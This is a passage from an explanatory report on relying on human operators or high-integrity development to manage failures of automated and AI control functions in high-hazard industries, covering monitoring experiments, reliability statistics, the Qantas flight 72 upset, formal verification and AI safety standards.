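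That conclusion is too strong for some functions. A driller can see that the well is flowing without calculating the correct valve position. The task is impossible only if the operator has to check the decision itself and has no simpler sign of its effects. But the effects of functions in the grey area are often hard to observe.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as happened with the cooling-water fault in the simulated chemical plant. Bainbridge proposes designing the automation to monitor its own movements for unusual ones and to fail obviously. The monitoring helps against faults in the plant, but much less against faults in the monitoring program.

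*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that relies on other people's experiments, so it cannot show how large any of these effects are. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. That warning has become more relevant because most people who learned to run a plant by hand before 1983 have now retired.

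The rarity of serious failures makes the skill problem worse. Suppose a control function fails dangerously once every 10 years and five crews share the shifts. Each crew will face that failure about once every 50 years, so most operators will never see it. Dealing with faults in other equipment will maintain some of their general skills, but they will have to learn the response to this failure from training.

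### Experiments on noticing failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people detect failures that automation has missed, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people took part in two experiments on a desktop flight simulation, in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine sometimes missed.

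For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were substantially worse at catching malfunctions the routine missed than those whose automation varied. But when monitoring the systems was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was.

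This suggests that people had other work to do and moved their attention away from a routine whose behaviour had stopped changing, rather than simply becoming unable to watch. Dividing attention this way is sensible most of the time, so it is hard to eliminate by telling people to be careful. A control room operator with permits to approve and phone calls to answer is in much the same position as the busy participants.

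Operators can still miss failures when monitoring is their only task. In a later flight simulation with a single automation failure, more people detected the failure if it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten, whether they also had flying tasks or only watched. In related experiments, raising the automation's reliability to realistic levels also severely impaired monitoring. All of these sessions were far shorter than the months or years for which a plant's automation may work without a serious failure.

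Researchers distinguish two ways people rely too much on automation. Complacency means assuming everything is fine and therefore not checking. Automation bias means assuming the system is probably right, and so following a wrong recommendation or overlooking a danger it has not pointed out. Markussen and colleagues expect language models to increase the risk of automation bias, because fluent, realistic language can make a bad plan convincing. They also worry that people who use these models for harmless office tasks will get used to their shortcomings and carry the same habits into more dangerous work.

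### Why better automation can still make a weaker barrier

Accidents can fall even when operators catch a smaller share of errors. Suppose an old controller makes ten dangerous errors a year and the operator catches 90% of them, so one causes an accident. A better controller makes only one dangerous error a year, but the operator, who now sees very few, catches half. Accidents fall from one a year to one every two years, so the company was right to install the better controller.

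The operator's risk reduction factor has meanwhile fallen from 10 to 2. An analyst who still credits the operator with a factor of 10 will predict one accident in ten years, when five will occur. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the danger of assuming that improving the controller leaves the operator's performance unchanged. A company that assumes this will count risk reduction that the improvement has partly removed.

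### What 18 experiments found

The broadest attempt to measure this trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It covered 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The researchers expected more automation to improve performance while the automation works and worsen performance when it fails. They call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

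A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over a later stage. The stages, in order, are collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1, where more automation always goes with a lower result, to +1, where it always goes with a higher one.

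| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down completely | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the process is doing and where it is heading. A person who loses it by supervising a task without taking part is "out of the loop". The figures support the expected pattern, although the workload result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

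These numbers measure how consistently results move in one direction, but indicate little about the size of the effect. An average of −0.34 does not mean operators respond 34% worse. The calculation also treated every result that was not statistically significant as a tie, so an experiment with too few people to detect a difference counted as one in which automation had no effect. A plant owner cannot use these numbers to calculate the probability that an operator will fail.

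The researchers found the steepest trade-off where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of the six measured performance after a complete breakdown, and both used students. The finding is plausible, because choosing an action forces a person to think about the state of the process, but two student experiments are weak evidence for a design rule.

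### Whether results from students apply to plant crews

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, examines the other four closely. One used military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and another used military personnel whose experience only partly matched a futuristic scenario. The other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots on tasks much closer to their own jobs.

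The experiment with controllers was the only one of the four that measured performance after a complete breakdown, and it found no effect of automation. In the experiment with pilots, performance in routine use was better with more automation. The meta-analysis also cites that experiment as evidence for worse performance when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the evidence may support predictions for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but is of little use for predictions about complex plants.

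Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested licensed nuclear crews on realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The crews used a computerised procedure system at different degrees of automation, including a manual version. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. More automation neither reduced workload nor made the crews worse at handling failures.

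Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the support system itself disappears or gives wrong instructions. In the experiment, a valve did not close, but the computerised procedures kept working. One would expect a better support system to help a crew with a broken valve.

They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings differed from the main results, with crews reporting more problems with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation. Each group also had only eight crews. If more automation raised the chance of a failed response from one in ten to three in ten, eight crews would be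 expected to produce about two failures instead of one, and chance could easily hide that difference.

The first objection is decisive for functions that nothing independent can check, because there the automation causes the unsafe state. The experiment still suggests that removing support software to keep people sharp could do harm, since plants also have ordinary equipment failures, and software that works may help a crew handle them.

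Experiments with students could either overstate or understate how well plant crews perform. Crews should have an advantage because they know their process, work together and have practised emergencies. But an operator who has watched the automation work correctly for ten years may trust it more than a student who first used it an hour ago, and so may check it less. Nuclear operators are also licensed, so a refinery or drilling company could not assume that its own crews would perform as well.

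After its first three baseline experiments, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 2018 to test formerly licensed operators to see whether the findings carried over, using both an analogue full-scale simulator and a digital one that covers part of the task. The same approach would be useful for process automation, where it would mean giving experienced operators a controller that goes wrong without an alarm. Until someone does this on a sufficient scale, the student experiments are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't reliably show how large it is in a plant.

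### What Havtil has seen in the industry

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the regulator Havtil, describe what it has learned from audits and meetings with companies since 2018 and from studies it commissioned. Many experts and managers told them that an AI system would be safe because a human in the loop would detect problems and intervene. Yet some developers and managers seemed unaware of research on how well people can monitor automation or how their ability to intervene declines.

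Companies sometimes involve future users in a project to address such problems. Lootz and colleagues found that these users may join late or concentrate on normal operation rather than on whether the system and its operator could stop an accident. Human performance specialists seldom take part, and safety delegates, who represent the workforce, are often absent. The regulator also saw little assessment of workload or of whether people trust a system too much or too little, even where the plan depends on someone stepping in.

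Risk assessments usually covered one person using one system. A driller's cabin or a central control room contains several people and many systems, and two systems may need attention at once. An operator who could catch either fault alone may miss one when both occur, especially if the faults have a common cause. Counting on the same operator in two separate risk assessments then overstates the protection.

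Some suppliers did not always tell buyers what digital solution they were using, or when they had changed it. This affects supervision because operators learn what is normal from the system's past behaviour. After an unannounced update, they cannot tell whether unfamiliar behaviour is an improvement or a fault.

This evidence comes from experienced inspectors with unusual access to companies, but it is not a survey. Lootz and colleagues do not say how many companies, audits or projects they mean by "many". Havtil chooses its audits based on risk, so they may not represent the industry as a whole. The paper also describes developers who knew major accident risks well and wanted to test their systems properly. The findings show that reliance on people is common enough to worry the regulator, but they do not show what proportion of projects get it wrong or how often an operator would fail.

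The lack of recorded accidents doesn't show whether human supervision works. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* says that companies have reported no AI-related incidents to the regulator and that nobody has investigated one. But the industry has no criteria for reporting such incidents, and Havtil has seen no systematic reporting inside companies. An operator who notices bad advice and ignores it has prevented an incident, but may leave no record of the advice or the decision to ignore it, even though such records would be especially useful for judging supervision.

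### Better displays and human-centred design

Supporters of human supervision can reply that many of these failures come from bad design. Markussen and colleagues recommend human-centred design, in which engineers start with the work people have to do. They find out where and how people will use the system, specify what the users need, then design and test repeatedly until the design meets those needs. Before deciding what to put on the screen, they would ask how the driller is supposed to discover a miscalculated pressure.

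The right display depends on how much time the operator has. For urgent decisions, Markussen and colleagues suggest a few essential values, clear visual or sound signals, and brief descriptions of recommended actions. An operator with more time can use more background information. They also want systems to warn people when the displayed information may be wrong, but a system can do this only if it can detect its own problem.

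They report that human-centred design has worked well for new installations and modifications on the Norwegian continental shelf, but they give no measurements showing that people detected automation failures more often. The 2014 meta-analysis found no evidence that clearer displays of what the automation was doing had reduced the harm from a breakdown, but it had too few suitable experiments to rule out a benefit.

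Bainbridge's more concrete suggestion was to show the main process values on displays wired directly to the instruments and use software displays for detail. The driller would then have separate flow readings even if the control system's screens were wrong. Direct wiring addresses the first step in the list, whereas better graphics on the same computer mostly help with the second and third.

### Explanations of what the AI is doing

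Explainability and transparency can both help an operator understand an AI system. Explainability, as Markussen and colleagues use the term, means showing the reasons or factors behind an output, usually afterwards. Transparency means showing what the system is doing now and what it plans to do next. For example, an explanation might show that a drilling controller opened the valve because the fluid density changed, and a transparent display might show that the controller plans to open it further over the next minute.

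Knowing the controller's reason for a decision and its next planned action can help an operator spot an unsuitable decision. If the stated reason is a density change and the driller knows that nobody has changed the fluid, the driller can recognize the error. Knowing the next planned action also gives the driller a little more time. Markussen and colleagues consider this kind of insight essential for monitoring systems whose recommendations or actions affect safety.

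But an explanation does not provide independent detection, because it comes from the system the operator is trying to check and normally relies on the same sensors. If a density sensor is wrong and the driller has no other information about the fluid, an accurate explanation of the controller's reasoning will make the wrong action look sensible. Markussen and colleagues therefore treat such support as only the first line of defence and still call for information produced independently of the AI.

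Choosing a model that people can understand may also reduce performance. Lootz and colleagues point out that deep neural networks can improve predictions while making it harder for people to understand them and step in. They advise choosing a transparent model at the start of a project if people will rely on it for safety-critical decisions. A company that chooses the more accurate model instead should reduce the credit it gives the operator, since it has made the operator's job harder.

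### Training on failures

The result from Parasuraman and colleagues suggests that people watch better when they have reason to expect failures. But a company cannot reasonably make its control system less reliable to keep operators alert. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing the failure rate would make operators distrust the computer. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because people made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

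Simulators avoid this problem by keeping the artificial failures away from the plant. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Static pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults, but not those that show only in how readings change over time.

Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but they can give operators faults that are new to them and teach general ways of investigating, such as comparing flows in and out when a level reading looks odd. The case for human supervision depends on operators handling unforeseen situations, and this training is the best preparation for them. Drilling only written responses would prepare operators for cases that software could probably handle already.

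None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained participants on automation failures, so its results may exaggerate the problem for a company that trains its crews well. For the same reason, the experiments can't be used to estimate how much such training would help. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators get so little practice on the job. That makes it hard for a company to promise lower training costs as a reason to automate.

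### Keeping people active in the task

Operators can keep their skills by controlling the process themselves for a short time in each shift, as Bainbridge suggested. This works if a person can still control the process safely. It is less suitable where the company has used automation to operate closer to a limit than any person could. The crew would first have to move the process further from that limit, and some processes may be too fast for manual control no matter how wide the margin.

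Another approach is to let software collect and analyse the information but leave the choice of action to a person. The boundary found in the meta-analysis weakly supports this. A display might show the driller that the well is probably flowing, along with the evidence, without offering a button for the recommended response. This makes routine work slower and less consistent, and routine work is often what the company wanted to improve. Markussen and colleagues warn that if the system instead makes recommendations and waits for approval, operators may become "button pushers" who accept whatever it proposes.

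The available time limits all of these remedies. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown usable if the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators may gain time by using responses they have practised until almost automatic. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She wrote that the process should not be built if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

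### Testing an actual crew

A company that wants to rely on its operators can test them in a simulator, much as it would test an independent detector. The trial should give the crew their normal workload and then make the automation go wrong without an alarm. It should run from the start of the unsafe state until the process is safe, so that it covers every step from the first sign to the final action.

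If crews succeed in 29 out of 29 independent trials, the company can be 95% confident that they would succeed at least 90% of the time under the same conditions, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor of 10. If they fail once, they need 46 trials in total to support the same claim.

Such trials are hard to arrange because each crew can be surprised by a given fault only once. A plant with five crews cannot run 29 fresh tests of the same fault, so it would need to use a range of faults or combine its results with those of similar plants. People in a simulator also expect trouble, which probably makes them more alert than they would be during an uneventful night shift. If the crews fail often even in the simulator, the company has good reason not to count them as an independent barrier, but consistent success shows only what they can do when they are alert.

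## Building the function itself to high integrity: the case and whether it can be shown

If neither instruments nor crews can reliably catch a control function's failures, a company can try to make those failures rare enough to accept. This requires a high-integrity function, which is developed under strict rules so that people can rely on it without an independent barrier. Aircraft and railway manufacturers have worked this way for decades. Their record shows that very reliable software exists, but it is much harder to show in advance that a particular program is that reliable.

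### Why aviation and railways build this way

If a process has no safe stop and nobody can take over in time, some function has to work. An airliner, for example, cannot shut down its flight controls for repair in mid-air. The simple backup controller described earlier also has to work once it takes over.

A function that fails less often also causes fewer unsafe states of every kind, including those that no sensor or person would have recognised. High integrity therefore has an advantage over barriers, which act only on the unsafe states they can detect.

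Strict development can therefore be worthwhile even if it is imperfect. If it makes dangerous failures 100 times rarer than the planning limit for an ordinary control loop, that reduction is ten times what analysts usually credit to an operator.

### How Airbus developed the A330's flight controls

Airbus developed the flight control system of its A330 and A340 airliners in the early 1990s. Computers in this system move the control surfaces and can push the nose down by themselves if the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes the development in detail.

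The engineers first listed the ways each function could fail and classified each failure by its effect on the aircraft, from minor to catastrophic. The worse the effect, the less likely they had to make the failure. They wrote the functional requirements in a graphical language in which every symbol had one formally defined meaning. This left less room for misreading and let Airbus generate much of the code automatically.

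Safety analysts, who are generally not the system's designers, then traced each dangerous event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and each equipment fault forward to its effects. For redundancy, three separate units supplied the flight data, so the computers could compare their values.

Airbus simulated the whole system before building it. Engineers then tested the real computers on benches, on a ground rig with the aircraft's systems installed, and in flight. After a design change, they also checked that existing functions still worked. The final safety assessment was more than 2,000 pages long.

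A high-integrity project also keeps records that link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so that an independent reviewer can look for gaps. The rules also cover software the supplier buys. Markussen and colleagues name VxWorks and QNX as real-time operating systems with versions certified for safety-critical use.

Most of this cost is the same however many copies the supplier sells. If development cost $50 million, an invented figure, it would add $50,000 to the cost of each aircraft in a run of 1,000, but $2.5 million to each drilling-rig system in a run of 20. Markussen and colleagues consider building the function itself to high integrity by far the most demanding of their four strategies, and in many cases they expect the others to be far easier ways to manage the risk from AI.

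### How much failure-free running supports a claim

Suppose a function fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT). If that chance is only 5%, a clean record of T hours would be surprising for a function with that failure rate or a worse one. The owner can then claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. For any confidence C,

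e^(−λT) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the owner needs about 3 ÷ λ hours.

| Claimed dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit | 20 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (0.00001) | 300,000 | 34 years | 1.7 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 17 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 170 years | 3.4 years |
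| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 1,700 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 17,000 years | 340 years |

The owner of the pressure vessel described earlier was tempted to trust a control loop that had run for fifteen years without trouble. That record, about 131,000 hours, supports a claim of no more than one dangerous failure in five years. IEC already lets an analyst assume a lower rate of one dangerous failure in eleven years.

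A large fleet therefore provides evidence and spreads the cost. An offshore supplier with 20 identical units in constant use could support a claim of 10⁻⁶ within the life of the equipment, but not 10⁻⁷.

One failure during the test raises the required time from 3 ÷ λ to about 4.7 ÷ λ, but a claim is still possible provided that nobody changes the software. An owner who finds a dangerous fault, however, will want to fix it. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the count must restart after a fix unless the supplier can justify keeping the earlier hours. The same applies to a new software version, different hardware or a different pattern of use.

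### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once every ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy could expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they could expect to wait 114 years.

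Using published data on six programs, Butler and Finelli found that measuring how quickly a program improves as engineers remove its bugs, then extrapolating, would still take impractically long. One program failed on 98% of inputs after one bug was removed and on fewer than one in 1,000 after six were removed. If it kept improving at that pace, it would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. The other five programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

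Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6, but the total running time rose by a factor of almost 12. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need more failure-free running before they can trust the repair.

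Redundant software does not avoid the problem. In another of Butler and Finelli's calculations, three programs vote once a second, and each fails once in a million executions. The probability that the system fails in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be as high as 1% if they do not. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

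Butler and Finelli's argument is about measuring reliability and does not show that ultra-reliable software is impossible. They saw two alternatives, accepting a less demanding target or giving up on experimental proof, and found neither appealing.

### Running the test in a simulator

High reliability may be easier to show by testing in process plants than in aircraft, because many processes change slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one new input a day could in theory reach their target in 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubted that this would help much, because slow systems usually do more work on each input, and someone or something must also check every answer.

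Computing has since become much cheaper. One hundred computers, each simulating the process 1,000 times faster than real time, can complete 300 million simulated hours in about four months. In theory, this is enough to support a claim of 10⁻⁸.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a later look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that fast computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment behaves like the real world and whether the program that judges each answer is right. If a simulator leaves out one way a transmitter can fail, no amount of testing on it will show how the controller responds to that failure.

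### Adding evidence from before the test

In addition to a program's test results, engineers know who wrote it, how it was checked and how similar programs have performed. A Bayesian assessment uses this evidence to set an initial degree of belief about the failure rate, then updates that belief with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini used this method to show how little a test contributes by itself. An assessor who starts with no opinion and then sees a program run for a million hours without failing should expect only a 50% chance that it will run for another million without failing. Strong initial confidence helps, but most of the final confidence then has to come from that initial belief rather than from the test. In one of their examples, engineers want even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only 1,000. They essentially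 have to believe that the program meets this target before they start testing.

Conservative Bayesian inference, a more recent approach, requires less of the assessor, who states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ per hour. The calculation then gives the most pessimistic result consistent with those beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, made an early case for treating this kind of doubt formally. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution.

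The table applies their formula to an invented case in which a function has run for a million hours without failing, counting each hour as one demand. The last row uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an assessor with no opinion.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Chance of another million clean hours |
|---|---|
| 90% | At least 96% |
| 50% | At least 82% |
| No opinion | 50% |

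In the first row, the worst case is that the remaining 10% of belief falls on a failure rate of about one per 1.4 million hours. A function that failed much more often would probably have failed during the test, and one that failed much less often would carry little risk over the next million hours.

Without any prior confidence, an assessor would need about 27 million clean hours to reach the same 96%. The 90% prior confidence therefore replaces 26 million hours of testing, and someone has to justify it. A company might do so by pointing to its earlier projects. By another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas, if all n earlier projects met the target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so the company needs eight successes and no failures to reach 90%. But it would have to know that each of those eight functions had achieved 10⁻⁸, which takes 300 million clean hours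 per function.

Bayesian methods are therefore more useful for moderate targets than for extreme ones. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. He warns that a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where the numbers are available.

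Littlewood and Strigini also argue that no single limit applies to all software. Some nuclear protection systems could in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system, so evidence can support much stronger claims about them than about an air traffic control network.

### Why standards prescribe methods instead of failure rates

When engineers show that a safety function meets its SIL, they calculate the probability of random hardware failures but not of software failures. Markussen and colleagues explain that the software development rules are meant to be strict enough to make dangerous software failures negligible by comparison. They concede that this simplification is open to criticism, but standards in many industries use it because nobody has a better method.

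RTCA, which publishes the aviation software standard DO-178C, warns in a passage quoted by Daniels and Tudor that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". IEC 61508 has caused more confusion because each SIL comes with both a numerical target and a list of software methods. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still did not agree on what following the methods for a given SIL proves about the resulting software.

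*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that the standards also have no measure of how effective the software methods must be. This matters less for a shutdown that compares one pressure with one limit, because a reviewer can examine the whole program. In a complex function that must run all the time, software mistakes may be the main danger, and nobody has calculated the risk they pose.

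Daniels and Tudor object to software failure rates altogether. Their example is a program that counts its own executions, works perfectly until the counter passes 65,535, and then is certain to fail. A long run without failure is therefore no evidence that the next execution will succeed. Another program might run for almost four years and then fail on 29 February.

Supporters of statistical testing reply that the program is predictable but its inputs are not. This is a fair answer for faults triggered by unusual inputs, but not for the counter. Either way, the objection does not make high reliability easier to show. If the assumptions behind the testing formula are wrong, a clean record is weaker evidence than the table of required hours suggests.

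Daniels and Tudor report that the European aviation regulator, EASA, will not accept development rules as the only protection against a shared mistake that could cause a total loss of flight control. EASA promotes separately written programs, as in N-version programming, while the American regulator takes a different view.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three flight-data units began sending false values in short spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. According to the ATSB, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

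The computers normally averaged the angle readings from units 1 and 2. If either reading differed too much from the other two, they ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled single spikes well, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could let a false value through as the stored value expired.

The remembered value was itself part of a correction. During a test flight in December 1991, Airbus had found that two wrong readings could make the computers reject the one correct reading. Engineers redesigned the calculation, simulated and tested it again, and concluded that it could withstand any failure of a single unit. ATSB reports that the new safety assessment identified only one possible cause of such a pitch-down, wrong data from two units at the same time. Airbus calculated the probability of that as less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

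The calculation may have been right, but it did not cover what happened. The manufacturer of the data units had not identified this kind of failure, and Airbus had seen only a few spikes on any one flight. EASA told the investigators that regulators would not normally look closely at a design change like this.

The failure happened once in the fleet's more than 28 million flight hours, equivalent to one aircraft flying continuously for about 3,200 years. That rate, about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, was within the range the regulations allowed for a "hazardous" effect, the class below catastrophic. If the true rate had been 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of seeing such an event in that time would have been slightly less than 3%. But an aircraft has many possible failures, each with its own target, so it is less surprising that one of them exceeded its target.

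Even with the one failure included, the same record of 28 million hours supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that this kind of pitch-down occurs less than 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. Few offshore functions will ever run for so many hours, and even that limit is about 170 times the rate calculated earlier for a function that must meet a target of one accident in 100,000 years without any barrier.

The passengers' safety depended on seat belts as well as on the software. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and injuries were more common and more severe among people who were unbelted or standing. A seat belt helps protect people whatever causes the upset, just as keeping people out of a crane's lifting area helps protect them whatever goes wrong with the lift.

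### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof can show mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, provided certain assumptions hold, whereas testing checks only a sample of inputs.

The setpoint limiter on the reactor described earlier is small enough to check by reasoning. Its last step replaces any value above 86 °C with 86 and any value below 76 °C with 76, so the output must lie between 76 and 86 °C. This argument covers every request the optimiser could make, whereas even a billion tests would cover only the requests tried.

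But the argument assumes that the request is an ordinary number. It could instead be the special value "not a number", which a computer can produce from an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. This value is neither above 86 nor below 76, so a carelessly written limiter passes it through unchanged. A proof about the actual code, with the computer's real arithmetic, would expose this mistake, but one about a simplified description of the code would not.

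A proof about the real code can be correct and still prove the wrong property. The optimiser described earlier, which raised the feed strength, kept every setpoint within its permitted range but left the reactor unsafe.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. They also worried about mistakes in the proofs, though they expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

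Flight 72 shows a limit of formal methods and a way they could have helped. Airbus had written its requirements in a formal language, but a proof that the code matched them would have missed a flaw in the requirements. The engineers had also concluded that no failure of a single unit could cause a pitch-down. If they had tried to prove this for every possible sequence of false readings, including spikes 1.2 seconds apart, the proof should have failed and revealed the flaw.

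Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is manageable only if engineers design the system to suit it. This is another reason a supplier cannot easily add high integrity to a finished control function.

### How far neural-network controllers can be verified

A neural network that has finished training is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can also prove things about it. In a common type, each artificial neuron is either active, passing on a positive input, or inactive, outputting zero. If the set of active neurons is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula that a solver can check. But a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so solvers try to rule out large groups of them at once.

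A faster method passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values, but it can raise false alarms. Suppose two neurons always output the same number as each other, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the ranges gives a range of −1 to 1.

In 2026, these methods work best for small networks with few inputs and for narrow properties, such as never opening the feed valve more than 20% when the reactor is above 95 °C. They suit process controllers better than camera systems because a plant engineer can write such a rule in numbers, whereas nobody can write a formula that picks out every image of a person standing under a load. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) adds that small changes to an input can unpredictably change a network's output, and that changing a single pixel can fool an image classifier.

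Proving that the reactor will never pass 105 °C is harder, because the solver has to combine the network with a model of the reactor and follow both through many steps, with the uncertainty at each step carrying over into the next. The proof is also only as reliable as the reactor model, and it has to be redone whenever the network is retrained. *Learning When to Act* and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, both from 2026, still back up the learned controller with a simpler one.

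Measured error rates do not supply the missing evidence. Adler and Klaes wrote in 2022 that networks for common classification tasks misclassified between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases, whereas a SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Networks have improved since then, and many classification errors are harmless. But the testing formula applies to networks too, so a better average score does not by itself show that dangerous errors are rare enough.

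### Whether AI-written proofs reduce the cost

Formal proof has long been expensive because specialists had to write most of it. AI systems can now write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, which could reduce that cost.

This matters for control software because nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof. A separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if it is wrong. Markussen and colleagues describe two ways to handle AI-generated code in critical systems. Engineers can check the code as if a person had written it, or they can qualify the AI tool, which means showing that it is trustworthy enough for them to skip some checks. In 2024 they thought qualifying such a tool for highly critical code would probably be impossible. If the AI supplies a proof along with the code, engineers can qualify the much smaller checking program instead.

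The saving could be largest after the initial development. A supplier that changes one part of a controller has to show that everything else still works, and AI might redo the proofs faster than specialists could. Suppliers would then be less tempted to leave a known weakness in place to avoid the cost of recertification.

However, success in mathematics does not show how much AI would save on industrial controller code. Someone checking a known theorem already has a statement to prove, while the engineers of a pressure controller first have to decide what "safe" means for a particular vessel, given its pipes, fluids and ways of failing. AI can help by listing cases they have forgotten, but the checking program cannot verify that the list is complete.

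Proof is also only part of the cost. Suppose it makes up 40% of the hypothetical $50 million development cost and AI makes it free. The supplier of 20 rig systems would then add $1.5 million to the cost of each instead of $2.5 million. The remaining $30 million would still go to hazard analysis, certified hardware, physical testing and independent review. AI may reduce some of those costs as well, but any thruster tests a rig has to do at sea will still run in real time.

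### What the standards ask of AI in safety functions

The main international document on this subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It covers AI built into a safety function, AI used to control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and AI used as a tool for developing safety functions. The certification company Nemko notes that TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but no mandatory requirements.

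ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part successor, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three uses, including risk factors, methods and system architecture. In the ISO/IEC proposal, Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026.

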